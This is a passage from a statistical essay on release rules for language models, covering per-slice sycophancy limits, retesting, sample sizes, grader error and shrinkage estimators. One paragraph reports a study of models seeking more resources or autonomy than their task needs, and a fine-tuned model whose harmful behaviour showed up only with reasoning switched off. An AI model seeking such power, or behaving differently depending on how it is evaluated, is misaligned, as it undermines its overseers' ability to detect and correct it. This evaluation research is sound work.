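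For a single release to everyone, testing slices in a fixed order doesn't change the decision under Rule B, since every slice has to pass. It can save work if the developer tests the weakest slices first and stops when one doesn't pass. Under Rule A, a fixed order could miss failures in later slices, because testing would stop at the first slice that the data don't show to fail. If relationship advice came first and looked fine, nobody would check the other topics.

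### Retesting until a candidate passes

Rule B's 5% limit applies to one candidate that the developer tests once. A developer whose candidate fails will usually adjust it and try again. Suppose each new version still has one slice just above the maximum allowed rate, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, after ten attempts and 64% after 20. Under Rule A with a Bonferroni correction for nine slices, the candidate whose failing slice had a rate of 16% already had a 47% chance of release on the first test, and a single retry would raise this to 72%.

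Collecting new conversations for each attempt doesn't prevent this accumulation. Reusing the old ones adds another problem, because the developer can gradually fit the model to the test. A model might learn to push back on the relationship questions in the test but remain just as sycophantic on other relationship questions.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tried to fit a model to the test data. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and tested 50 changes on the same 100 observations. Each test had a 10% error rate. Without a correction, the developer approved at least one harmful change in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the model had improved by at least 0.02 on a measure of how well it ranked cases, when it had gotten worse by 0.025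 on average. The corrected methods approved a harmful change about 10% of the time, as intended.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem even without deliberate fitting. When they tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data and released any that passed, they released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced that figure to 3.0%. This correction depends on the number of candidates, not the number of slices, so a developer who allows ten attempts under Rule B would test every slice at 0.5% on each attempt.

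Dividing the error rate by the number of attempts is enough only if the developer learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. If testing stops at the first pass, every earlier attempt must have failed, so a developer who always responds to the same history in the same way has only one possible candidate for each attempt, or ten candidates over ten attempts. If the developer keeps using the same data after a pass, the history can be any sequence of passes and failures, and Renggli and colleagues divide the error rate by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, instead of ten. Their system avoids this larger correction by requesting a new test set after every pass.

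A developer who also sees which slices failed learns much more. With nine slices, a failed attempt can produce 511 patterns of passes and failures, and each might lead to a different next version. But the developer can't repair a failing slice without knowing which one it is. The practical solution is to look for the weak slice in a separate set of development conversations and use the release test only for the final verdict.

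## How much test data each slice needs

Rule B requires the data to show that every slice passes. A developer who follows it will block many sound candidates unless each slice has enough test conversations. Before testing begins, the developer can calculate how many each slice needs.

Suppose the limit on sycophancy is 10% and the candidate's true rate is 5%. The developer accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of passing this candidate. With p₀ for the limit and p₁ for the true rate, one test needs about this many conversations:

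n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate, and z depends on the power. For 80% power, z is 0.84 and n is 183, which is enough for an aggregate floor.

With nine slices, an 80% chance that all of them pass takes a power of 97.8% in each, by the same calculation as for Spotify's guardrails. This raises z to 2.01 and n to 347. The developer therefore needs about 350 conversations in each slice and some 3,100 in total, 17 times as many as for the average. Candidates closer to the limit need far more:

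| True rate in every slice | One average | Each of nine slices | Nine slices in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 183 | 347 | 3,100 |
| 7% | 557 | 1,125 | 10,100 |
| 8% | 1,303 | 2,698 | 24,300 |

The developer doesn't know a candidate's true rate in advance, so choosing a sample size means choosing how low that rate must be for the candidate to pass reliably. With a 10% limit and 350 conversations per slice, a slice passes if 25 or fewer are sycophantic. A candidate with a true rate of 8% would pass a given slice about 31% of the time and would almost never pass all nine, so the limit is in practice considerably stricter than 10%.

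Under Rule A, which blocks a release only if the data show that some slice fails, extra data serves to catch bad slices. A Bonferroni correction for nine slices raises the 1.645 to 2.54, so keeping the same 80% chance of catching a failing slice takes about

((2.54 + 0.84) / (1.645 + 0.84))² ≈ 1.85

times as many conversations in each slice. (The factor is slightly smaller if the slice is far above the limit.)

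### Sampling by slice

A developer sampling at random would need to draw about 35,000 conversations to get 350 from a slice with 1% of traffic. Most of the others would come from slices that already have enough.

The developer can instead draw 350 conversations from each slice. A classifier may still have to sort through 35,000 conversations to find the rare ones, but sorting is much cheaper than having the candidate reply to all of them and grading the results. Simply pooling the equal samples would give the equally weighted average, E, so the developer has to apply the traffic weights to get the usage-weighted average, R. With n conversations in each slice, the variance of that estimate is

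Var(R) = w₁²r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + … + wₖ²rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

Sampling every topic equally gives a somewhat less precise estimate of R than a random sample of the same total size. With the traffic shares of Anthropic's nine guidance topics, and assuming equal rates across topics, the developer's 3,150 conversations (350 per topic) would estimate R about as precisely as 1,960 random ones. The aggregate floor needed only 183, so the same data are easily enough to test both floors.

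### Rare failures

Some honesty failures are so rare that a developer hopes to see none in the test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this rule of three, no failures in 300 conversations supports a rate below about 1%, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a failure.

Requiring zero failures blocks many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 conversations, and a 93% chance across nine slices of 300. Allowing one failure per slice raises the required sample to about 470 conversations per slice, but lowers this model's chance of failing a given slice from 26% to 8%.

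The rule counts only the failures that the grader finds. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated grader for agents that carry out transactions and found that it caught roughly a fifth of the defect patterns. If a grader catches one failure in five, finding none in 300 conversations supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good replies will also raise about six false alarms in 300 conversations with a perfectly honest model, so a person has to check each flag.

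### Giving both models the same prompts

Under a no-regression rule, the developer can save data by having the current model and the candidate answer the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard treatment of these calculations for language models, recommends analyzing the difference between the two models on each prompt. The variance of that difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

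The two models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the covariance is usually positive and pairing reduces the noise without adding questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. But his assumptions (a variance of 1/12 for each model and a correlation of 0.5) give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not the 1/9 he uses, so about 730 questions would be enough.

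Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing reduces variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the paired variance was about the same as the variance of a single model, which is half the variance of an unpaired comparison. Suppose sycophancy in one slice rises from 9% to 12%. A developer who gave the two models different prompts would need about 1,640 per model for an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided 5% test. If pairing halves the variance for sycophancy too, about 820 shared prompts would be enough.

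Pairing does nothing for an absolute floor, because that concerns only the candidate.

A developer can also ask each question several times and average the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 when the developer also averages many answers per problem. But repetition removes only the randomness in a model's answers. In an example of Miller's, asking each question four times halves the variance, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, while using four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters. Repetition is therefore most useful in slices where new prompts are hard to find. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random to get by with less data, since that changes the behavior under test.

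### Conversations that come in clusters

All these sample sizes assume that the conversations are independent. They aren't if one person contributed several, or if a developer wrote ten versions of one scenario. With m conversations per cluster and a correlation of ρ between conversations in the same cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a developer builds a slice of 350 conversations from 35 scenarios with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the slice provides as much information as about 95 independent conversations.

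Real tests show effects of this size and larger. Miller found that standard errors that allow for clusters were 3.05 times as large as ones that ignore them on DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages. Since variance is the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) repeated each coding task 13 times and had design effects from 2.4 to 12.4, so at the upper end 13 repetitions gave barely more information than one.

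Translating the same prompts into every language also creates clusters. These make the average over languages, used for the aggregate floor, less precise, but they don't affect the Portuguese estimate, because each prompt appears only once in Portuguese. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, accounting for these clusters raised Miller's standard error by a factor of 1.88, so the 2,500 questions gave about the same precision as 700 independent ones.

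In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a paired test with 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or autonomy than its task needs. Each question had six paraphrases, and he clustered the results by question, treating the 30 questions as the independent units. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points when a model gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points when it did so 63% to 85% of the time. A slice with a high failure rate therefore needs more data to detect the same change. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

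Kaplan also tested every model twice and compared the two results. The 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of 40 cases, about as many as expected. A developer can run this check on the current model before relying on a no-regression rule.

A large sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong slice. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate of acceptable answers was only 1.2 points lower than after training on good advice alone, a difference that could easily have been chance. With reasoning switched off, it did 30.4 points worse.

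### When the grader causes the failure

More data reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a grader that is wrong in a consistent direction. Two numbers describe such a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. If the true rate is r, the developer will see

observed rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

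Suppose the true rate is 5% in two languages and the grader's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 98% in one and 92% in the other. The observed rates are

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.1%

The second language fails a 10% floor only because of the grader. Specificity matters this much because 95% of the replies are acceptable, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them raises the measured rate substantially. Testing more conversations would only make the developer more confident in the wrong rate.

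If the developer knows the grader's error rates, the formula can be reversed to recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the limit instead:

observed limit = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true limit

A true limit of 10% becomes an observed limit of 10.8% in the first language and 16.2% in the second, and the candidate is below the limit in both. But grader errors also bring the candidate's observed rate closer to the limit and add noise. To keep the power used earlier, the first language now needs about 520 conversations instead of 350, and the second needs about 950.

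Those figures assume that the developer knows the grader's error rates exactly. In fact, people have to estimate them by labeling a sample of replies in each language, and the test by Feng and colleagues allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. By their formulas, even with unlimited machine grading, the developer would need people to label roughly 240 random conversations in the first language and 640 in the second. Without the grader, labeling 350 would be enough in either language. The grader therefore saves human work in the first language but adds to it in the second, unless the developer combines human and machine labels more efficiently.

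Measuring a grader once and reusing the result everywhere would save labels, but it is risky because a grader's accuracy can differ from one model's answers to another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one model's correction for grader error to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

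This matters for no-regression rules, which rely on the grader treating both models alike. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. Fiedler found that they can change with the model. His two models came from different companies, though, and a grader's errors probably change less between successive versions of one model.

Ordinary error bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader and its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined safety and ideology tests and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for these choices.

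### How graders perform across languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a study by government AI safety institutes and partner agencies, measured how often people disagreed with an automatic grader in ten languages. They disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, which include English and Kiswahili. The amount of training data in a language is therefore a poor guide to where the grader will fail. The test used harmful requests, and the most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then helped anyway, which the grader often accepted. Most languages had few human annotators, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual judgment.

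Graders can also apply a different standard to each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight graders professional translations of the same replies in 23 languages and found higher scores in languages with less training data. With one cutoff for all languages, the share of replies that a grader accepted differed by up to 43 points between languages. The gap was 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B. These gaps are probably larger than a 10% floor would produce, because the researchers set the cutoff at the median score, and many replies score close to the median. The direction is still worrying, because if models are more sycophantic in languages with less training data, as Shah and colleagues found, a lenient grader could hide the problem.

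The obvious remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each language. The researchers object that users could defeat it by mixing languages, since language-identification software mislabeled 44% of their mixed English and Hindi prompts as English. That is a serious problem for a filter on live traffic, but not for a release test, where the developer knows the language of every prompt.

Translating the grader's instructions into the language of the reply is a less dependable remedy. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million scores from four graders in 27 languages. For the same replies, translated instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32.

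Some results are more encouraging. In *AfriGuard* (2026), people agreed with more than 87% of a grader's safety labels in a study of African languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.63 across South Asian languages. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement.) But the correction needs the grader's specificity in each language, which overall agreement doesn't give. Many researchers skip the check in languages with little data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found that researchers tended to trust graders too much and usually relied on a single one.

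Honesty tests have the same problem when software checks facts by searching for evidence. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that such a system's error rates varied more with the language of the claim than with the country it was about, probably because searches in some languages return worse evidence.

### How well graders detect sycophancy

How well a sycophancy grader matches people depends heavily on what it has to detect. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a grader that judged whether a model's answer was sycophantic agreed with each of three people on 95.5% to 97% of 200 replies. Broader judgments are harder to grade. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy from 1 to 4 and tries not to penalize empathy. A grader there matched the human score on 78% of the validation replies but only 59% of a held-out set.

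*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how assistants use long-term memories, gives enough detail to work out both error rates. Its sycophancy grader caught 25 of 31 failures and correctly accepted 14 of 19 good replies, a specificity of 74%. If that specificity held in ordinary use, a model with a true sycophancy rate of 5% would appear to have a rate of 29%. The apparent rate would probably be lower, because most of the 50 test replies were failures and ordinary conversations contain more replies that are plainly fine, but 19 good replies are far too few to confirm this.

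Human labels also vary. Keough had five people rate Gemini's replies for sycophancy. The average kappa between two raters was 0.21 on the five-point scale and 0.58 when they judged only whether a reply was sycophantic. His grader agreed better with the raters' combined verdict, at 0.78, but the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00 because only 9 of the 73 replies were sycophantic. A developer who wants to measure a grader's sensitivity in each language needs many more sycophantic replies than that. At a true rate of 5%, a random sample of 350 conversations contains only about 18.

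## Estimating small slices with data from the others

Some slices will never have the roughly 350 conversations that a separate floor requires. If a developer can find only 20 relationship questions in Lao, the measured sycophancy rate will have a standard error of roughly 5 to 10 points. The developer can then estimate the rate partly from the other slices. Survey statisticians developed such methods, called small area estimation, for surveys that are large overall but reach only a few people in each town.

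### How shrinkage works

Shrinkage pulls a slice's noisy result toward what the other slices suggest. A standard formula, which Fay and Herriot introduced in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, mixes two numbers:

estimate = γ × own result + (1 − γ) × shared prediction

The own result is the sycophancy rate in the slice's test conversations. The shared prediction can be the average over all slices, but it usually comes from a regression on known traits of the slices, such as how much training data a language has. The weight γ is

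γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the sampling variance of the slice's own result, and σ² is the variance of the true slice rates around the prediction. A developer can estimate σ² from how much more the slices' results vary than sampling noise would explain.

Suppose 6 of 20 conversations in a slice are sycophantic (30%), the shared prediction is 10%, and true slice rates vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then

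d = 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.0105

γ = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.0105) ≈ 0.19

estimate = 0.19 × 30% + 0.81 × 10% ≈ 13.8%

The standard error is √(γ × d), or about 4.5 points, less than half the 10-point standard error of the slice's own result. With a 15% limit and a one-sided 5% test, the estimate would have to be below about 7.6% to show that the slice passes and above about 22.4% to show that it fails. At 13.8%, the slice would not block the release under Rule A, which blocks only on evidence of failure, but it would under Rule B, which requires evidence that every slice passes. If 60 of 200 conversations were sycophantic instead, γ would be 0.70 and the estimate would be 24%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, so the slice would clearly fail.

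Shrinkage adds bias, but it usually removes more variance, so the estimates are closer to the truth on average. It also corrects for the tendency of the worst of many slices to look worse than it is. In the earlier example of 100 slices that all had a true rate of 9%, the worst measured rate was typically about 20%. A developer who used shrinkage would find σ² close to zero and estimate about 9% for every slice.

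The result depends on how the developer calculates d. The example calculated it from the slice's own 30%, which makes the weight depend on luck. A slice with 1 sycophantic conversation in 20 would get a weight of 0.51, so good results would count for more than bad ones. If the developer calculates d from the predicted 10% instead, γ rises to 0.36 and the estimate rises to 17%, which pushes it over the limit.

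### Early tests on demographic groups

Two papers from 2024 showed that shrinkage works well for small groups of people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that predicts which diabetes patients will soon return to the hospital. The researchers drew samples of 5,000 hospital admissions and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 admissions, and one had only six. Their regression includes a term for each trait and one for each exact combination of traits, with a penalty that pulls the terms toward zero unless the data support them.

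Herlihy and colleagues checked the estimates against the results for all 73,988 admissions from which they had drawn their samples. The regression was much more accurate than each group's own sample results, especially for small groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than standard ones. Two older, simpler forms of shrinkage were about as accurate. Intervals based on each group's own variance missed the true value too often, but pooling the variance across groups fixed this.

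In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to several customers who use the same model, each with their own test data. In one experiment, they trained an income classifier on California census data and tested it in 50 other states and territories. Using the other places' results typically halved the error of the group estimates and improved them in all but two places. The method needs only group averages and sample sizes, which business customers may be more willing to share than their conversations.

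### A few human labels and many automated ones

A developer can also get more out of the slice's own conversations. Prediction-powered inference combines many automated labels, which may be biased, with a few human ones:

estimate = h + λ × (G − g)

People label a random sample of the slice and find a share h sycophantic. The grader flags a share g of the same sample and a share G of the whole slice. The estimate for the slice is h + λ(G − g), where λ sets how much weight the grader's results get. Suppose people find 7% of the sample sycophantic, and the grader flags 14% of the sample but 12% of the slice. The sample probably has a higher share of sycophantic replies than the slice, so the estimate should be below 7%. With λ = 1, it is 7 + (12 − 14) = 5%.

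*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that, for any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased. λ affects only the precision, and λ = 0 ignores the grader. With the best λ and unlimited machine grading, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times that of an estimate from the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels.

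This can save a lot of human labeling. In the previous section's example, where the grader raised more false alarms in the second language than in the first, the method of Feng and colleagues took roughly 240 human labels in the first language and 640 in the second, compared with 350 in each without the grader. With the best λ, prediction-powered inference would need roughly 110 and 220. But with λ = 1, the second language would need more labels than without the grader, because the grader's many false alarms would add more noise than its correct flags remove.

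Finding the best λ is difficult with few labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) found that, with 40 labels or fewer, intervals were too narrow when the same labels were used both to choose λ and to correct the grader. Fixing λ at 1 made the intervals more reliable, but it makes the estimate less precise when the grader is poor.

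Emmenegger and colleagues borrow data from other slices more cautiously. They use the other slices to learn how the grader's scores relate to human ones, then correct the result with the slice's own labels, so the estimate stays valid even if the slice is unlike the rest. They tried this on 72 comparisons of how chatbots answered election questions for different users, with 14,400 human ratings, and got narrower intervals. They also proved that this recalibration improves on a well-chosen λ only if the relationship between the grader's scores and people's is curved. A straight line always fits two points, so recalibration can't improve on a well-chosen λ when the grader answers only yes or no.

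### Combining both methods

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) combines the two approaches. The method first calculates a prediction-powered estimate for each slice, with λ chosen from all slices together, and then shrinks it with the Fay-Herriot formula. The automated scores therefore make the slice's own result more precise and also improve the shared prediction.

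A second version uses a taxonomy that groups slices into broader categories. It adds an effect for each category, so the estimate for a slice relies more on data from that category than from others. For example, the estimate for questions about divorce would rely more on other relationship questions than on questions about careers.

The researchers tested both versions on data for which they already had every label, so they could draw small samples repeatedly and compare the estimates with the truth. One dataset contained the answers of Microsoft's model phi-4 to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. A 10% sample gave about 27 questions per type. As automated predictions, the researchers tried the answers of an older model specialized in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and each question's past difficulty (the share of earlier models that got it right). The table shows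 the typical error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| Method | Math model | General model | Past difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice's own labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned λ | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Combined method | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Combined method with taxonomy | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

For every method, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time, averaged over slices. Doubling the labels would have reduced the error of the slices' own results from 8.2 to 5.6 points, and the best combined estimate reduced it by almost as much. This gain required a strong predictor. Shrinking toward the plain average of all slices reduced the error only to 8.0 points.

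The other dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 chatbot replies that users rated for satisfaction from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the replies as the traffic of one service and divided them into 63 slices by model and conversation type. A language model, gpt-5-nano, guessed the rating of every reply for about six dollars. Its guesses had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the slice averages, so they were much more useful for the shared prediction than for any single reply.

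With a 10% sample, the typical error was 2.5 points using the slices' own ratings and 1.5 using the combined method. In the quarter of slices with the least precise results, the 95% intervals shrank from 15 points wide to 7. Average coverage stayed between 94% and 96% for all methods.

A developer will probably see less improvement than this before a release. The 1.5-point result used facts about each reply, including whether the user had chosen it over an alternative, and users haven't yet made that choice for an unreleased candidate. The best result using only the language model's guesses was 1.9 points, from the taxonomy version. Satisfaction is also a poor stand-in for sycophancy, since people tend to like agreeable answers.

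### Samples from user feedback

All these methods need a random sample, or at least one in which the developer knows each reply's chance of selection. Replies that users complain about are easier to collect, but estimates based on them can be badly wrong. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from PRISM in which replies that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analyzed them as if they were random. The correlation between a reply's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03, but the estimates were off by a similar amount at every sample size. Larger samples gave narrower intervals, so the intervals contained the true value less often as the samples grew.

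Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because the grader's errors on complaints may differ from its errors on other replies. Users rated the replies they chose about 28 points higher than the ones they rejected, but gpt-5-nano's guesses for the two groups differed by only about 5 points.

With sycophancy, the bias could easily hide a failure. Suppose 12% of replies are sycophantic, and users are half as likely to complain about them as about other replies. Only 6.4% of complaints would concern sycophantic replies, so the model would seem to meet a 10% limit. Collecting more complaints wouldn't remove this bias. A developer can still include extra complained-about replies in a test if it sets each reply's chance of selection itself and weights the reply by 1 divided by that chance.

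### When a slice really is different

Shrinkage prevents false alarms by discounting extreme results from small samples, but it discounts accurate extreme results just as much. If the slice with 20 conversations truly has a 30% sycophancy rate, the estimate would average 17% with a weight of 0.36 and 14% with a weight of 0.19. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates toward smaller differences between groups, which could make a model look fairer than it is.

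Under Rule B, shrinkage can let a slice pass without any data. If the shared prediction is 5% and true rates vary by 2 points, a slice with no conversations gets an estimate of 5% and an upper bound of about 8.3%. That is below a 10% limit, so the slice would pass untested, much as small subgroups did under No Child Left Behind.

Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, had this problem when its Hospital Compare website estimated each hospital's death rate from heart attacks and shrank the results of small hospitals toward the national average. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, fitted the same kind of model to two years of records and tested it on the next six months. At the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients, 28.3% of patients died within 30 days, but the model predicted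 23.1%. Among similar patients at the busiest hospitals, 19.8% died and the model predicted 21.6%. The model predicted a gap of 1.5 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual gap was 8.5.

The same could happen with languages. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, models were usually more sycophantic in languages with little training data, which probably also have little traffic. Shrinking the rates for these languages toward the average of all languages would make the models look less sycophantic in them than they are.

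One remedy is to improve the prediction. When George and colleagues let the prediction depend on how many patients a hospital treated, the predicted death rate at small hospitals rose to 28.4%, almost exactly right. A developer could similarly include the amount of training data in each language. This helps only if the weakness follows a pattern the developer has included, so it would not reveal an update that damages Khmer alone. Earlier models' results are a strong predictor, as the benchmark test showed, but using them is risky under a no-regression rule because they pull the candidate's estimate for each slice toward the current model's rate, and so toward the conclusion that nothing got worse.

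The developer can also check whether the predictions fit the data. No small hospital had enough patients by itself to reveal the error in Medicare's model, but together they had 1,302 in the six-month test. Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding a trait to the regression improves its fit. Kawano and colleagues repeatedly hold out part of the sample to estimate each method's error. In the PRISM tests, their estimate of the chosen method's error was 1.07 times the true error, compared with 4 times for an uncorrected version.

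These checks work on many slices at once, so they can easily miss a single odd one, and small samples also limit them. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in how often the hospital model missed patients who returned, but cautioned that the intervals were too wide to conclude that the groups were equal. In the example with a 10% prediction, about 4% of slices would show 6 or more sycophantic conversations out of 20 even if every assumption held. With 38 languages, a developer should expect one or two such results, so a rate of 30% in one language is weak evidence that it is unusual.

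The usual intervals assume that true slice rates follow a bell curve. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) shows that they can miss the true rate far too often when that assumption is wrong. It proposes wider intervals that don't need the assumption, but these guarantee 95% coverage only on average across slices. With 40 slices, intervals that always contain the true rate for 38 and never for the other two would meet that guarantee. *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) acknowledges the same limitation for subgroups in medical studies. The good coverage in the tests by Kawano and colleagues is also an average. A per-slice floor needs a guarantee for each slice, and when the guarantee is only an average, the intervals are most likely to miss for the slices most unlike the rest.

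The most dependable remedy is to collect more data for slices where γ is low, because those estimates are mostly borrowed. In the example, γ is 0.19, so about four fifths of the estimate comes from the shared prediction. Raising γ to 0.8 takes about 144 conversations if the slice's rate is near 10% and true rates vary by 5 points. If true rates vary by only 2 points, it takes about 900, which is enough to judge the slice without borrowing. A fixed minimum for γ can therefore require far more data than the decision needs.

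Shrinkage is safer for choosing which slices to test further than for clearing them. The developer should pick slices with a low γ as well as those with a high estimate, because the estimate for a small slice stays near the prediction even when the model does badly on it. The developer can then judge each chosen slice on new conversations from that slice alone. If there are no more real Lao conversations to collect, a Lao speaker has to write some, or the slice remains untested.

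## Comparing release rules on one example

Here is an invented assistant with four slices, whose developer has to decide whether to replace the current model with a candidate:

| Slice | Share of traffic | Sycophancy rate, current model | Sycophancy rate, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work advice | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Health | 35% | 7% | 4% |
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 18% |
| Spirituality | 3% | 20% | 32% |
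| Usage-weighted average | | 9.05% | 6.02% |
| Equally weighted average | | 14.5% | 14.25% |

The developer knows these rates exactly, so the rules below lead to different decisions only because they reflect different values. In 10,000 conversations, the candidate would have 339 fewer sycophantic conversations about work, health and relationships, and 36 more about spirituality.

### What each rule decides

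| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate limit of 10% | Release | The average is 6.02% |
| Equally weighted limit of 10% | Block | The average is 14.25% |
| 10% in every slice | Block | Relationships and spirituality are above 10% |
| Different limits by slice | Block | Spirituality is above its own limit |
| No regression beyond 2 points | Block | Spirituality rises by 12 points |
| Combined rule | Release and investigate | Only a slice on the watch list got worse |

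The aggregate limit can't stop this candidate: even if every spirituality conversation were sycophantic, the average would be only 8.06%.

The equally weighted average barely moves because the 12-point rise in spirituality cancels most of the other slices' combined 13-point drop. But the average depends heavily on how the developer defines the slices. Splitting work advice into three slices and health into two, with the same rates, would bring it down to 9.6%, and the same model would pass. An equally weighted average is more useful as a warning, because when it barely changes while the usage-weighted average falls by a third, some small slice has probably gotten worse.

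A 10% limit on every slice blocks the candidate for exceeding it in two slices, but the current model exceeds it in the same two. Blocking the candidate leaves people who ask about relationships with a rate of 25% instead of the candidate's 18%. The rule makes more sense for a first launch, where blocking means nobody gets the assistant, or for a developer who would also withdraw a current model that fails.

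A developer can set a different limit for each slice, based on how much harm sycophancy does there and how low a rate is achievable. Suppose the limits are 10% for work, 5% for health, 20% for relationships and 25% for spirituality. The candidate exceeds only the spirituality limit, while the current model exceeds the limits for health and relationships, so the developer would block the candidate and keep a model that exceeds more limits. The two reasons for varying the limits can conflict, because sycophancy may do the most harm in the conversations where it is hardest to train away, and limits based on what models can currently achieve would be loosest there.

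The no-regression rule blocks the candidate for something the update made worse. But with a 2-point margin, it would let work advice go from 6% to 8%, which adds 100 sycophantic conversations per 10,000, nearly three times as many as the rise in spirituality adds. If the developer instead set each slice's margin according to its traffic, so that no slice could add more than 100 such conversations per 10,000, spirituality could rise by 33 points, and small slices would have almost no protection.

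For the combined rule, suppose the developer keeps the aggregate limit of 10% and protects two slices, health with a limit of 5% and relationships with a limit of 20%. Neither may get worse by more than 2 points. Spirituality goes on a watch list. If a slice on the list gets worse by more than 5 points, staff read a sample of its conversations before the release and set a date for fixing it. The developer releases the candidate unless staff find something serious. If the developer had also protected spirituality, the same rule would have blocked the candidate.

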